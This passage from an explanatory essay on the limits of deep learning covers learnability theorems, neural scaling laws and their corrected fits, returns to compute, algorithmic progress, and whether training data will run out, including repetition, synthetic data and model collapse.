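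The result is compatible with the failure on parity because a network that learns from single examples can use details that averaging obscures. Abbe and Sandon also prove that if each step uses the average gradient over all inputs, with a tiny amount of noise, a network of polynomial size fails on parity for any starting weights, even after nearly 2^(*n*/10) steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 bits.

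Abbe and colleagues later showed that larger batches can work too if the computer calculates gradients precisely enough. The rounding unit must be smaller than 1/(8 × batch size), which takes about 13 bits of precision for a batch of 1,000 examples and 23 bits for a million. If the rounding is much coarser at the same batch size, gradient descent is no more powerful than methods that use only approximate averages, and those methods cannot learn parity. Abbe and colleagues note that developers often train networks with only a few bits of precision.

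The theorem could support Furman's conclusion even if deep learning did not resemble Solomonoff induction. If networks trained by gradient descent can match every efficient learner, then no efficient learner can have a lasting advantage over all such networks, whether or not the networks are biased towards short programs. The theorem also compares networks with learners that people could build, rather than with an ideal that no computer can run.

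But the assumptions are unnatural. The initial weights already contain a complete learning algorithm, and gradient descent only runs it. Developers start from random weights, and the theorem gives no reason to think that training would then produce anything similar. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that networks with random starting weights cannot efficiently learn a function if the outputs of such networks hardly correlate with it. They also see no obvious practical reason to replace an algorithm with a network that imitates it. The theorem does rule out a general proof that deep learning cannot learn something that another efficient method can. Any claim of such a ceiling has to specify the initial weights, the batch size and the precision to which it applies.

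Pretraining may bring practice closer to the theorem. A pretrained model starts its later training with weights that are far from random and already let it learn from examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 could. Nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining can produce learning algorithms as general as those Abbe and Sandon built in by hand.

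## How quickly do the returns to scale diminish?

Even if deep learning has no ceiling, each gain could require so much more computation or data than the last that progress would effectively stop. Researchers estimate these requirements from scaling laws, fitted formulas that give the loss as a function of parameters, data or computation. The best-known law for language models implies that a tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the loss that scaling can still remove.

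### The formula and how researchers fit it

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the law from which most later work starts. For a transformer with *N* parameters that has trained on *D* tokens,

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the fitted irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The size term, *A*/*N*^α, is the extra loss from limited parameters, and the data term, *B*/*D*^β, is the extra loss from limited training data. Both are power laws, so multiplying *N* or *D* by ten always shrinks the corresponding term by the same factor. If α is 0.35, ten times as many parameters reduce the size term to 10^(−0.35), or about 45%, of its previous value. The formula assumes that the model is trained on each token only once, and repeated tokens lower the loss less than new ones.

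To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then searched for the constants that brought the formula closest to the measured losses, comparing the logarithms of the losses and limiting the influence of large errors so that a few odd runs could not distort the result. They started the search from many different guesses because it can get stuck on a poor answer.

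### How the laws developed

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger shares of their data. In every field the error fell as a power of the amount of data. Theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones were between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, and about 20,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.07. Better architectures lowered the whole error curve but did not make it steeper.

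Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found similar laws for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation, while the shape of the network hardly mattered. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by only about 5% (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

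Kaplan and colleagues' formulas let the loss fall toward zero, though the researchers knew that the curves must level off because text is partly unpredictable. Their trend for computation would eventually predict a lower loss than their trend for data allowed. The two trends crossed at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, at a loss of roughly 1.7 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) They conjectured that this might be the point at which a model has extracted all the reliable information in text.

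The crossing depended on Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most new computation on larger models. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. With that much more data, Kaplan's two trends run almost parallel, with exponents of 0.048 and 0.050, and the conjecture loses most of its basis.

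According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), later studies traced the disagreement to details such as how Kaplan's group counted parameters and the computation in the last layer, and how it tuned its training runs. The paper's own tests confirmed Hoffmann's advice.

But Hoffmann's published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The computer's search had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made matters worse. Hoffmann's group had also reported a margin of error so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version is

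loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

Newer work questions the form of the equation. Because it adds the size and data terms, it implies that extra data lower the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that larger models benefit more, and proposed

loss = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

If *k* is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to small models of their own and predicted the losses of three much larger ones. The average error was 0.7% with the new formula and 5.2% with Hoffmann's. On another group's models, the new formula reduced the error at the largest scales only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%. The choice of formula matters for planning because the recommended ratios of data to parameters differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of leading models.

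*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) criticises Hoffmann's formula for fitting poorly and having no theoretical basis, although *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since derived the same form from a theoretical model. When the first paper replaced the formula with a small neural network, the error in predicting held-out losses fell by almost half, but the estimated returns to computation were similar, with an exponent of 0.16 instead of 0.178.

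### A worked example

Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. If developers divide each budget between parameters and data in the best way, the reducible loss, meaning everything above *E*, falls as a power of computation with the exponent

αβ/(α + β) = (0.3478 × 0.3658)/(0.3478 + 0.3658) ≈ 0.178

Hoffmann's group tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the corrected formula, the size term for this model is 0.081 nats and the data term is 0.075, so the reducible loss is 0.157. The table shows what the formula predicts if parameters and data then grow equally.

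| Computation | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 34% of the reducible loss (1 − 10^(−0.178)). Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much computation (2^(1/0.178)), and removing 90% of it takes about 400,000 times as much.

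The formula also shows how much dividing a compute budget badly raises the loss. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used nearly as much computation as Chinchilla, but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its size term is just 0.050, but its data term is 0.132, which gives a total loss of 2.000, higher than Chinchilla's. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

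### Does the fitted constant reveal a ceiling?

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret *E* as the entropy of natural text, *H*. Their reasoning starts with the best possible predictor of any kind. To its loss they add the shortfall of the best transformer with *N* parameters, and then the shortfall from limited training. They assume that the transformer's shortfall shrinks to zero as *N* grows, which is exactly what a believer in a ceiling would deny. If transformers do have a ceiling, the fitted constant also includes its cost, *C*:

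fitted *E* = *H* + *C*

A value of 1.82 could mean that *H* is 1.82 and there is no ceiling, or that *H* is 1.5 and the ceiling adds 0.32 nats per token. The two cases produce identical losses at every scale.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares two designs for models that process images as well as text, and gives both the same floor because they predict the same data. The paper is unusually explicit that this is a structural assumption that the fits cannot verify. It adds that the interpretation requires both designs to be able to eliminate any error due to their architecture.

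When Hestness and colleagues trained translation models of a fixed size on more and more text, the error followed a power law plus a constant. The constant reflected the models' limited capacity, as theory had predicted, and not the entropy of the data.

The value of *E* is also uncertain. Hoffmann's original fit gave 1.69, and the corrected fit gave 1.82. The difference of 0.12 nats is more than three quarters of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the corrected fit. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same code data and found a substantial irreducible loss with Hoffmann's formula but one close to zero with a newer formula.

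A fitted floor can be too low or too high. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a fitted floor near zero for a network that classifies particle collisions, although the task has some unavoidable error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the curve for networks that compress and reconstruct a language model's internal signals fitted much better with a floor, although a large enough network could reconstruct the signals perfectly. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (Rosenfeld, 2021) studied a task without noise that the network could represent exactly, and found that the errors were still very far from the lower limit.

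One reason for these problems is that a floor and a very slow improvement look alike over a limited range. Suppose 0.3 nats of the apparent floor actually shrinks by 1% with every tenfold increase in computation. The first tenfold increase would lower the loss by 0.003 nats, but Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart only to within about 0.01 nats. Another reason is that a lower floor can compensate for a flatter curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* shows that leaving out the floor nearly halves the fitted exponent for one family of models.

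By a recent estimate, the best public models are close to the lowest loss that scaling can reach when they see only about a paragraph of context. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested models with 512 bytes of context and extrapolated to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model it tested, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, which would leave only 7% of that model's loss for scaling to remove. The floor may be much lower for a model given a whole book as context. As *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, seeing more of the preceding text can never make the next token less predictable on average.

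A scaling law therefore neither proves nor rules out a ceiling. Better evidence of a ceiling would be a different kind of learner achieving a loss below the transformers' floor on the same text with the same context.

### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the curves people cite as grounds for optimism show very poor returns. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. Most industries would consider a process a failure if its costs rose a millionfold to halve its errors.

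The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a much smaller figure, 49, because that figure is for halving only the reducible loss. This doesn't refute Ord, since by the same formula no amount of computation can halve Chinchilla's total loss. The disagreement is about whether reducible or total loss matters.

Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason to count only the loss above the floor. If someone added a string of random characters to every text, the total loss would rise and every later improvement would be a smaller percentage of it, though the model would be no less capable. Real text contains a lot of similar noise, such as arbitrary names and word choices, so a small percentage change in the total loss can reflect a large change in what the model understands.

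They also warned that smooth curves can hide sudden changes in ability. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, has since found evidence of this in more than a hundred training runs. The loss on an individual token in its context tends to fall in a fairly short burst, and many such bursts at different times add up to the smooth overall curve. A model trained with ten times as much computation may therefore fully acquire some rare skills even if its average loss falls by less than 3%.

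Small improvements also compound over long tasks. If a model makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps, it completes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. Halving the mistake rate to 0.5% raises its success rate to 8%, about twelve times higher. Loss is not the same as the rate of fatal mistakes, but the example shows why usefulness can grow much faster than accuracy.

The research institute Epoch AI measured how accuracy rises with training computation on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using models mostly from 2023 and 2024. Most models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations did no better than guessing. Above that, each tenfold increase in computation added about 12 percentage points. The loss had been falling for a long time before this ability appeared, which supports the reply to Ord. But at that rate, going from 50% to 86% would take a thousand times as much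 computation. Ord is right that each further step multiplies the computation required, and we cannot tell from the loss curve whether the resulting abilities are worth the expense.

### What determines the exponent?

A small change in the exponent greatly changes how much computation is needed. If the exponent for computation were 0.25 instead of 0.178, halving the reducible loss would take 16 times as much computation, rather than 49 times.

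One explanation of the exponent is the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways examples can vary. At a spacing of 0.1, it takes about 10 points to fill a line of length 1, about 100 to fill a square with sides of that length, and about 10^*d* to fill a *d*-dimensional cube. If a network's error on a new example is proportional to the distance from the nearest one it has learned, halving the error takes 2^*d* times as many examples, so the exponent is 1/*d*, or 0.1 for ten dimensions. Smoother functions are easier to interpolate and have larger exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* objects that sequences of tokens have no obvious geometry of this kind.

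Another explanation is that text contains many patterns or skills, a few common and most very rare. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) develops this idea by assuming that the *k*th most common pattern occurs with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−*s*), with *s* greater than 1. After a model learns the *K* most common patterns, the rest account for a share of occurrences proportional to *K*^(−(*s*−1)). If *s* is 1.5, the model must learn four times as many patterns to halve that share. If *s* is 1.1, so that rare patterns make up more of the text, it must learn 1,024 times as many. Wang's bursts of learning fit this explanation well.

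But it cannot be the whole explanation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of points, and the loss followed a power law even when all the links were equally likely and the data contained no power law. In further experiments, the exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 on text generated from pairs of adjacent words to about 0.5 on text generated by a small transformer. More complex data therefore seem to give slower returns, whatever the exact mechanism.

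If the exponent comes mainly from the data, a better architecture will reduce the computation needed by a constant factor without changing how fast returns diminish. Hestness and colleagues found this pattern, and the two designs in the image study had nearly equal exponents on text, about 0.097. On data that included images, though, the exponents were 0.38 and 0.30, so architecture can affect the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also reports preliminary evidence from small transformers that a different way of scaling initial weights and learning rates raises the exponent for model size from about 0.35 to 0.5.

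Changing the data is another option. Wang adjusted the mix of training text according to when its tokens become learnable, which made the loss fall 11% faster. This saving is useful but small compared with the factor of 49 needed to halve the reducible loss.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Computation spent after pretraining also has diminishing returns. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used for either reinforcement learning or reasoning. Ord compared the two slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) and concluded that a gain requiring 100 times as much computation for reasoning required about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning.

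Reinforcement learning gets little information from each attempt, whereas in pretraining every token provides feedback. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and learns only whether the final answer was right receives at most 1 bit. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it receives about 0.01 bits per attempt on average, because failure is almost certain in advance. Returns should therefore be best on problems the model can already solve some of the time, which is one reason to combine reinforcement learning with stronger pretraining.

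Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor-hours to measure these returns in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off below 100%. Some choices of method affected only how soon the curve levelled off, while others changed the final level. One method levelled off higher than another on the same problems, so the lower ceiling came from the method rather than the problems. Changing the method or starting with a larger model could raise it.

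A simple way to use more computation on a problem is to attempt it repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) reports that an open model solved 15.9% of a set of programming problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, an average gain of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. Repeated attempts help only if something, such as software tests, can identify a correct one.

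A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for longer reasoning on every question. A hundredfold increase in reasoning may therefore be worthwhile for an important proof but far too expensive for an ordinary conversation.

### How algorithmic progress shifts the curve

Scaling laws describe a fixed method, but methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how quickly by adding time to Hoffmann's formula. They treated a later model as if it had more parameters and data than it really had:

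effective parameters = *N* × e^(*a* × years)

effective data = *D* × e^(*b* × years)

The rates *a* and *b* measure how fast developers learn to get more from the same resources. Ho and colleagues estimated them from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. If a later model matches an earlier model's loss using half the computation, they count the reduction as algorithmic progress.

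Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers gain the equivalent of a tenfold increase in computation every 27 months without buying more chips. Their 90% interval is wide, from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to anything from a 64-fold gain per year to a gain of less than 50%.

The central estimate implies that improvements in algorithms over the nine years from 2014 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much computation. Actual computation grew about a millionfold in that time, so it contributed more. Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000 figure because they never observed such a large saving directly. Some improvements also help only at certain scales. The transformer, for example, can be less efficient than older designs when models are small.

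Individual improvements are easier to measure. Ho and colleagues calculated that following Hoffmann's advice instead of Kaplan's cut the computation needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers, which update a running memory as they read. The new model had about 7 billion parameters, like the original, and reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, which is equivalent to about 1.5 times as much computation.

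Differences in ability between models can reflect several kinds of progress. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 3.1-70B, released in July 2024, answered 45% of the GPQA questions correctly, compared with 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Llama used less than half of GPT-4's estimated training computation, but its advantage may have come partly from better data or later stages of training, which Ho and colleagues did not try to measure.

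The estimates of algorithmic progress also do not show what kind of progress it was. Versions of the model in which the exponents changed over time predicted the results about as well as the version with constant exponents, so developers may have made the curve steeper as well as shifting it. Most versions also set the irreducible loss to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it, so they cannot show whether any of the new algorithms lowered it. The data end in 2023, before the renewed fall in OpenAI's published losses.

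## Can the training data run out?

The scaling laws assume that developers can always find more text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by about 3%. If models and data grow equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, four times the compute calls for twice as much text. Good public text will therefore run short if these trends continue. Whether progress then stops depends on how much more models can learn from the same text, and on what else developers can use.

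### How much text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (Epoch AI, 2022, revised 2024). They estimated that Google's index contains 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure raised their central estimate to 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

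Much of this text is too low in quality to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated that, after removing duplicates, developers can train on 10 to 40% of it without losing much performance. They also estimated that repeating text during training is worth as much as having three to five times more of it. With both adjustments, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

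The largest training sets in 2024 held roughly 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold each year. At that rate they would reach about 330 trillion in 2028. The full forecast also accounts for limits on computing power. Its median date for a single training run to use the whole stock is 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. The date would be about a year earlier if developers train models on much more text than is optimal for the training budget. They often do, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run.

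Because demand grows exponentially, extra text delays exhaustion only briefly. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock adds about ten months, and multiplying it by ten adds a little over two and a half years. Social media and messaging services each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of this text would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. Using it would also be a grave breach of privacy, and rival companies control different parts of it. Hiring writers would not solve the problem either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

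An earlier version of the forecast predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. That was too pessimistic, since researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than books and other curated sources. The research organisation Forethought judged in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) that limited data quantity and quality were already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs somewhat. In its view, the shortage of good text also held back progress in 2025, but new methods such as reinforcement learning made up for it. Some leading developers do not publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders cannot check how much of the available text they have used.

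### What repetition costs

Developers can show a model the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what this is worth. In Hoffmann's formula they replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data:

effective data = *U* + 15*U* × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))

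*U* is the number of different tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant 15 comes from their fit.

| Passes through the text | Effective data, as a multiple of *U* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. After about 16 passes, the returns diminish quickly. The formula is too optimistic for large numbers of passes because it can't predict a rise in loss. Some models that repeated their data dozens of times got worse midway through training, since they had begun to memorise the text instead of learning from it.

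Newer studies suggest that no single constant fits all models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with runs of the same model on new text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102% as much as new text. They then looked for the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones, and found

critical number of passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

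This gives about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10.6 at 300. For a fixed stock of half a billion tokens, their fitted formula predicted the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, using more computation for a larger model or more passes raised the predicted loss. A fixed amount of text therefore also limits the useful size of the model, at least with their training method.

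Larger models seem to gain less from repetition. When Chai and Xiong held the text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses a formula in which the maximum gain from repetition varies with model size. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, its fit implies that repeats can add the equivalent of at most about four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, and about twice for one with 3 billion. In Muennighoff's formula, the limit is 15 times for both.

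If that trend continues, repetition will help least in the models that need the most data. But Qin and colleagues trained no model with more than 600 million parameters, so their figure for 3 billion is an extrapolation. The two studies also disagree about whether repeats become more or less valuable as the amount of text per parameter rises. Chai and Xiong blame working backwards from a fitted curve, which can turn a tiny error in the loss into a large error in the value of a token.

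### Learning more from the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go if text is limited but computation is not. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text using several methods. Where the loss kept falling as they made the models larger or used more of them, they extrapolated to an unlimited size or number.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Repeat the text and choose the best model size | 3.75 |
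| Also use much stronger weight decay | 3.43 |
| Average the predictions of many 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Average the predictions of many very large models | 3.17 |

The best weight decay was up to 30 times the usual value. It kept large models from memorising the text, so the loss fell steadily as model size increased. Averaging several models probably helps because models that start from different random weights pick up different patterns. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. The best system that Kim and colleagues actually trained, an average of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.

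Such a group of models takes a lot of compute to run, but its output can help train a smaller model. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained on the original text plus text generated by a group of eight, kept 83% of the group's advantage.

Others have since reported larger savings in data. In qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that hiding random words in the input during part of the training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also tested the claim that diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words throughout a passage, need less data than ordinary language models. With weak weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60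 and the ordinary model 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered these to 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the reported advantage came from comparing the diffusion model with a badly tuned ordinary model.

These experiments show that standard training wastes much of what is in its data, but they do not yet solve the shortage. The Slowrun models had 180 parameters per token of text, and the same ratio at 10 trillion tokens would require 1.8 quadrillion parameters. Kim and colleagues found similar savings up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggest the factor stays roughly constant beyond that. Even so, a factor of 5.17 would delay running out of data by less than two years at the old growth rate.

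### Synthetic text

A model can also write new training text, most simply by rephrasing existing documents. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford group added up to 32 rephrased versions of each document to the same 200 million tokens. The loss of a 300-million-parameter model on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and then levelled off. Reaching 3.41 with real text alone would have taken 1.48 times as much of it. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how one piece leads to the next raised that figure to 1.80.

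Some of this gain came from the knowledge of the rephrasing model, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the student, so the rephrased versions can include knowledge that the original documents lack. A developer at the frontier has no model trained on much more data to use in this way. But this added knowledge cannot explain all the benefit of generated text. In their earlier study, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write text for a new model of the same size. Trained on that text and the original documents, the new model did better than the best model of its size trained in the usual way.

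Larger experiments give mixed results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than 1,000 models, found that with a large data budget, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss as natural text alone five to ten times faster. Rephrased text alone was no faster. Qin and colleagues found that the benefit of paraphrases shrinks as models grow, and they extrapolate that it will almost disappear at 7 billion parameters. This may be partly because their paraphraser had only 1.7 billion parameters.

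Writing synthetic text also takes computation. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), preparing it took 19 to 27% of the total computation, but the results were better than those from repeating a small body of text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested artificial data with no basis in real documents, training first on computer-generated sequences such as nested brackets. When text was scarce, spending any share of the computation on this stage gave a worse result (a higher loss) than spending it on more passes through the real text.

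### Model collapse

If models learn from text that other models wrote, errors can build up over generations. As *RAG Collapse* (2026) recounts, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models trained repeatedly on their own output produce less and less varied text, and eventually text that no longer resembles the original text. They called this model collapse.

A die can illustrate model collapse. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, gets no 2, and makes a new die that matches the results. The new die can never show a 2. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73% of the time. If each new die is made from ten rolls of the previous one, more faces soon disappear, and none can return. Rare words and unusual facts can disappear from a model's output in the same way. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes two other sources of error: a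 model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best weights. The review concludes that collapse is inevitable if each generation learns only from synthetic data.

Developers have no reason to train that way. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when each generation learned from the original data as well as the accumulated synthetic data. In the example, the original rolls stay in the record, so no face that came up in them can vanish. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persists even with mixed data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. Meta's study found no damage from rephrased documents at any realistic scale, but found signs of collapse with mixtures that included textbooks a model had written from scratch.

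The practical danger is that developers can no longer tell which text was written by humans. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites an estimate, partly a projection, that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI has written or altered. The existing stock of human text is still available in older archives, but AI text reduces what each new year of the web adds to it.

### Checkable tasks, pictures and paid experts

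Synthetic data works best when something outside the model can check it. A program can give a model a large number to factorise and verify the answer at once. Proof checkers and software tests do the same for harder tasks. The check adds information the model didn't have about whether its attempt was right. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned entirely from synthetic geometry problems.

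A developer can produce such tasks in almost unlimited numbers, but each attempt yields little information, as the low returns to reinforcement learning show. The method stops working where nobody can easily check the answers, such as when interpreting history or choosing a promising research project. Forethought adds that skills gained through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only to a limited extent, so developers may have to build separate tasks for each kind of work.

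Images and video add information about how things look and move, much of which nobody writes down. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock of images is equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video to 1,350 trillion. The total is about three times the indexed web, which would not prevent a shortage for long. Much of it is also detail that no model can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 99% of the information in one collection of small pictures was unpredictable variation in the pixels. Scientific instruments produce far more data, such as genetic sequences, but it is unclear how much a language model can learn from such data.

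Paid experts can supply knowledge that is missing from the web. A finished financial model, for instance, doesn't show the steps that produced it. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build such models as demonstrations. Expert work is too expensive to replace trillions of tokens, so it is useful for filling particular gaps. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI companies would have about 300 years of experience of every job.

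Experts can also demonstrate only what people already know how to do. Forethought expects improving the data to become harder once models surpass experts, because the models will have to construct better examples than any that exist. It does not expect progress to stop there, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

### How can computation add information?

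The success of synthetic data seems to contradict information theory. Claude Shannon measured information by how unpredictable a message is. The data processing inequality, a theorem in his framework, implies that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about anything else. If a program turns one book into a hundred paraphrases, the paraphrases contain no information beyond what is in the book and the program. The same is true under Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program plus the book describes all the paraphrases. Yet AlphaZero started with the rules of a game and a short learning program, and ended up with megabytes of weights and superhuman play.

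Finzi and colleagues explain this by the learner's limited computing time. Shannon's theory assumes a learner that can work out every consequence of its data at once. A real learner can't, so a calculation that someone else has already done can teach it something. To measure this, they consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

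length of the program + expected loss on the data, both in bits

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure a learner with that much time can extract. The remaining loss measures how much of the data looks random to that learner. A sequence that alternates 0 and 1 has very little of either. Coin tosses have a high loss but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as any program can. The same is true of encrypted data when the learner doesn't have the key.

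They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its current state and the states of its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, networks had to predict the row 48 steps later.

- Under rule 15 the pattern is regular, and the networks soon learned it completely.
- Under rule 30 the result looks random, and they made no progress.
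- Under rule 54 moving shapes form and collide. The loss kept falling as training continued, and the networks absorbed far more structure than under the other two rules.

The three programs are almost identical, so their length cannot explain the difference.

Even the order of the data matters. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on chess games that gave the moves and then the final position, which follows mechanically from them. They trained another on the same games with the final position first, so that the model had to infer how the players might have reached it. The second model had a higher loss because its data was harder to predict, but it extracted more structure. It later solved chess puzzles about as well as the first model and was clearly better at judging who was ahead.

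This suggests that synthetic data made by a transformation that is easy to undo, such as a change of format, can add little. Searching for a proof or playing out a game can add much more if the result contains patterns a model can learn, which rule 30's output did not. The measure does not show whether those patterns are useful for any particular task.

It also gives a limit for a fixed body of text. Finzi and colleagues estimate that if the loss follows a scaling law with data exponent β, the structure a model can extract from *D* tokens approaches a maximum proportional to *D*^(1−β), however much computation it uses. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.366, doubling the text raises that maximum by about 55%. More computation can therefore make up for a shortage of text only until the model approaches the maximum. After that, the model needs new text, or new data from games, experiments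 and other calculations.

### How much data do people need?

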